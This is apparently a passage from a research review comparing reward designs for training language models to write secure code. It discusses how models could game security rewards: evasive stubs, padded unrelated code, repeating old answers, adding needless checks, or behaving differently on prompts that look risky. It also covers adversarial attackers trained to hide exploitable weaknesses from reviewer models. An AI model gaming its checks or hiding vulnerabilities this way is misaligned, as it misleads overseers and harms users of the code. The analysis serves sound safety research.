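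The pilot was too small to show whether a model learns this shortcut in training. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on 20 problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, 45% of the model's programs parsed. Of the three versions trained further with reinforcement learning, two fell to 15% and 25%, and the third rose to 60%. The third version also passed at least one test on one problem, while no other version passed any tests.

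All these programs received full marks for security, but 40% to 85% of each version's programs were not valid Python and so could not run. The three untrained models compared in the paper show the same pattern. StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of clean programs (99.7%) and the lowest share that parsed (20.2%), while DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model had the lowest clean share (96.3%) and the highest share that parsed (83.4%).

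The published average rewards of 0.40 to 0.41 also seem to leave out the partial credit. If 60% of programs parse and all are clean, the formula gives an average of at least 0.47. So the averages can't show whether partial credit raised the reward.

*PurpCode* measures function and security on different tasks. During reinforcement learning, the analyzer CodeGuru graded responses to about 78,000 prompts designed to provoke vulnerable code, and unit tests graded solutions to 46,000 ordinary coding tasks. A language model checked answers to 11,000 questions about security for needless refusals. The training also included 8,000 prompts that asked for help with attacks.

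A stub that triggers no warnings earns the full reward on a security task, while an ordinary coding task gives the full reward only to a program that passes the tests. Training on the ordinary tasks should discourage stubs in general, but a model could learn to write real programs when a prompt looks like an exercise and evasive ones when it looks risky.

The table compares Qwen2.5-14B before training, after training with SafeCoder, and after training with PurpCode. CodeLMSec measures only whether CodeQL finds a vulnerability, while CWEval requires a program to be both functional and secure.

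| Benchmark | Before | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python), functional and secure | 48% | 20% | 52% |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | 68.5% | 59.0% | 66.4% |

Unlike SafeCoder, PurpCode kept the model's general coding ability. The two score almost the same on CodeLMSec, so a security score alone would have hidden this difference. PurpCode gained almost 59 points on CodeLMSec but only 4 on CWEval, which probably amounts to a single task. Nobody measured whether the CodeLMSec programs did what the prompts specified, so some of the gain on that benchmark may come from programs that do less.

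### Rewards without any tests

Tests are hard to supply for tens of thousands of security prompts, and two other designs don't use them. SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, combines a trained judge's verdict on each program with a comparison to the answer the model gave to the same prompt before training. Its developers avoided analyzers partly because analyzers are slow, but *PurpCode* cut the time CodeGuru needed to check thousands of programs to under a minute by running them in batches.

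The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

A properly formatted answer gets $r_{\text{fmt}} = 1$, and a program that the judge calls secure gets $r_{\text{vul}} = 2$. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old answer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's syntax tree matches the old one. For four kinds of properly formatted answer, the formula gives:

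| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Old answer, judged vulnerable | 2 |
| Old answer with a small fix, judged secure | nearly 8 |
| Very short stub, judged secure | −3 or less |
| Unrelated code of the right length, judged secure | about 6 |

Multiplying by the length term heavily penalizes very short stubs. When that term is −2, a verdict of "secure" lowers the reward. But padding code that is unrelated to the task to the right length still earns three times as much as writing a working program with a flaw.

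If the judge accepts the model's old answer, repeating it is the easiest way to earn the full reward, whether or not the program works. In the packet example, a model that used to write the wrong-name version of `copy_name` would get the maximum of 8 for writing it again, so the design can preserve function but cannot improve it.

The SecCoderX experiments measured an effective safety rate, which counts each secure program in proportion to how well it works. SecCoderX raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average rate over two benchmarks from 32.5% to 35.8%, while two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered it to about 20%. SecCoderX reduced the model's functional score from 57.3% to 56.3%, while SafeCoder and ProSec reduced it to 40.4% and 37.2%. Across the three models tested, the earlier methods lowered the effective safety rate by between 14% and 54% of its original value.

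One of the two benchmarks used a language model to judge whether the code worked. The other, CWEval, has real tests, and SecCoderX's gains on it were less consistent. Scores rose by 1.4 points for this model and 3.9 for the 3-billion-parameter version, but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B.

Removing the syntax-tree term lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's functional score by 5.6 points but raised its safety rate by 2.0 and its effective rate by 0.5. Staying close to the old program seems to improve function but reduce safety somewhat, with little effect on the combined measure. Removing the length term did not make the model collapse into writing stubs either. Its functional score rose slightly and its safety rate fell by 5.7 points, which suggests that the length term mainly steered the model toward local fixes.

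The other design without tests rewards particular tokens. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, describe a data pipeline called Vul2Safe, which turns real vulnerabilities into repair tasks, and a training method called SRCode. In SRCode, a 480-billion-parameter teacher model reads each program, marks the tokens that implement a safeguard and decides whether the program has a vulnerability. Token $t_j$ in a program of $L$ tokens then gets

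$$r_j = r_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t_j \in T] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{vulnerable}]$$

where $r_{\text{orig}}$ comes from a separate reward model, $T$ is the set of marked tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative number that depends on how many vulnerabilities there are and how serious they are.

For `copy_name`, the extra reward would go to the bounds check, so a stub, which has no safeguards, would get none. But this reward has no maximum, because each marked token adds 0.2. The researchers also cap the penalty at 0.2, so if the cap applies to the whole program, one marked token offsets the full penalty. The easiest way to get a high reward is therefore to add checks, needed or not, unless the teacher leaves redundant ones unmarked.

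In one example, the task was to write code that reads an array index from a string and returns −1 if the index is invalid, without ending the program. A model trained with ordinary PPO wrote code that checked the index but printed an error and called `exit()` if it was invalid. This prevents the bad read, but in a server it would let any user shut the program down by sending an invalid index. The model trained with token rewards wrote code that returned −1 instead.

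On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote functional and secure programs for 28.9% of tasks before training and 32.7% after fine-tuning on finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Adding PPO without token rewards lowered this to 30.8%, while PPO with them raised it to 38.5%. Judging by the scores, the set probably has about 52 tasks, so the two kinds of PPO differ by about four tasks. The model's general coding scores stayed the same or improved. This is encouraging for a reward that uses no tests, but $r_{\text{orig}}$ and the fine-tuning may have helped preserve functionality.

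### Keeping the analyzer out of the reward

In October 2026, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, took the opposite approach and based the reward entirely on running the code. They trained two kinds of model against each other. Attackers edit a real web application, completing a development task while sometimes hiding a known type of weakness in the change. Defenders review the change and decide whether it is safe. The aim is a better reviewer, not a model that writes secure code, but the attacker's reward is a clear example of a gate:

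$$R_{\text{attacker}} = F\,(1 - q_B)$$

$F$ is 1 only if the change applies, builds, passes the tests and completes the task. An actual exploit must also work if the attacker was told to hide a weakness, and fail if it was not. $q_B$ measures how confidently and correctly the defenders judge the change. A stub or a broken change gets no reward, however badly it confuses the defenders. To get the full reward, a change must work and either contain a real weakness that every defender misses, or resist the exploits but look dangerous to all of them.

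A static analyzer runs as well, but only to label the type of weakness for reporting. To see what it would have done as part of the reward, Pahwa and colleagues compared its verdicts with the exploits on 600 changes:

| | Exploit works | No exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer reports the weakness | 390 | 35 |
| Analyzer reports nothing | 19 | 156 |

The analyzer missed 4.6% of the exploitable changes and flagged 18.3% of the others. These error rates are far lower than the analyzers' rates on ordinary model-written code, probably because this analyzer was given the weakness to look for and a safe version to compare with the change. Even so, a reward based on its verdicts would have rewarded attackers for 35 changes with no working exploit, and training would have encouraged them to produce more. An older version of the reward, a weighted sum of four scores, performed no better than the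 gated one.

Exploits also miss some weaknesses, because each one confirms only the type it targets. In a manual check of 60 supposedly safe changes, 2 arguably weakened security in ways that no exploit covered.

The gate in this experiment also removes some of the training signal. Two attackers attempt each task, and the task contributes nothing to the update if both fail the gate. About 70% of attempts pass, so both fail in at least 9% of cases. At a pass rate of 25%, both would fail in at least 56% of cases. The researchers required a pass rate of at least 25% before starting training, and first fine-tuned the attackers to reach it.

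The resulting 7-billion-parameter reviewer scored 64.8% on four applications it had not seen, compared with 59.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. A reviewer can also earn part of the defenders' reward without understanding the code, since a simple classifier that used the size of a change and the number of safety checks added or removed scored 57.9%.

### If tests are needed anyway

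Every design that reliably excludes stubs requires tests or a substitute for them. One objection is that if developers must supply good tests anyway, the generic check may add too little to justify its false alarms.

The evidence suggests that ordinary functional tests are not enough to ensure that generated code is secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that such tests may never exercise the behavior that matters for security. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* that a program can pass its unit tests and still allow command injection. In the REAL study, rewarding the largest model only for passing functional tests nearly eliminated safe database queries from its programs.

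A stronger version of the objection is that developers should also write security tests. Models can now help write them. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes a system in which one agent writes a functional test and a security test from the task description before another agent writes any code.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of showing such tests to models, without training any. They split the tests for 31 tasks into visible and hidden sets that covered different kinds of behavior or attack, and ran five models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. Showing a model the visible tests before it wrote a program raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average, though it lowered the share in two of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

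Models also revised programs that failed a visible test. Revision repaired 80 programs and broke none when the models received short, prioritized error reports, and it repaired 83 and broke 3 when they received full error logs. But programs that passed every visible test were not revised. On one benchmark, only 21 of 110 programs failed a visible test, and revision repaired four. In all the commonly used settings, some programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. A training reward based on the visible tests would have given those programs the maximum score.

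An analyzer can catch some flaws that tests miss, because it searches the code for a pattern and doesn't need an input that triggers the flaw. The best evidence that this helps in training comes from Le and colleagues' comparison of six rewards. Adding REAL's detector to unit tests and FALCON's attacks raised the joint rate on held-out tests by 8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, but by only about 2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. That reward averaged its scores instead of gating them. Nobody appears to have trained a code-writing model with the same analyzer and tests under both averaging and gating, so the size of a gate's advantage for security remains unmeasured.
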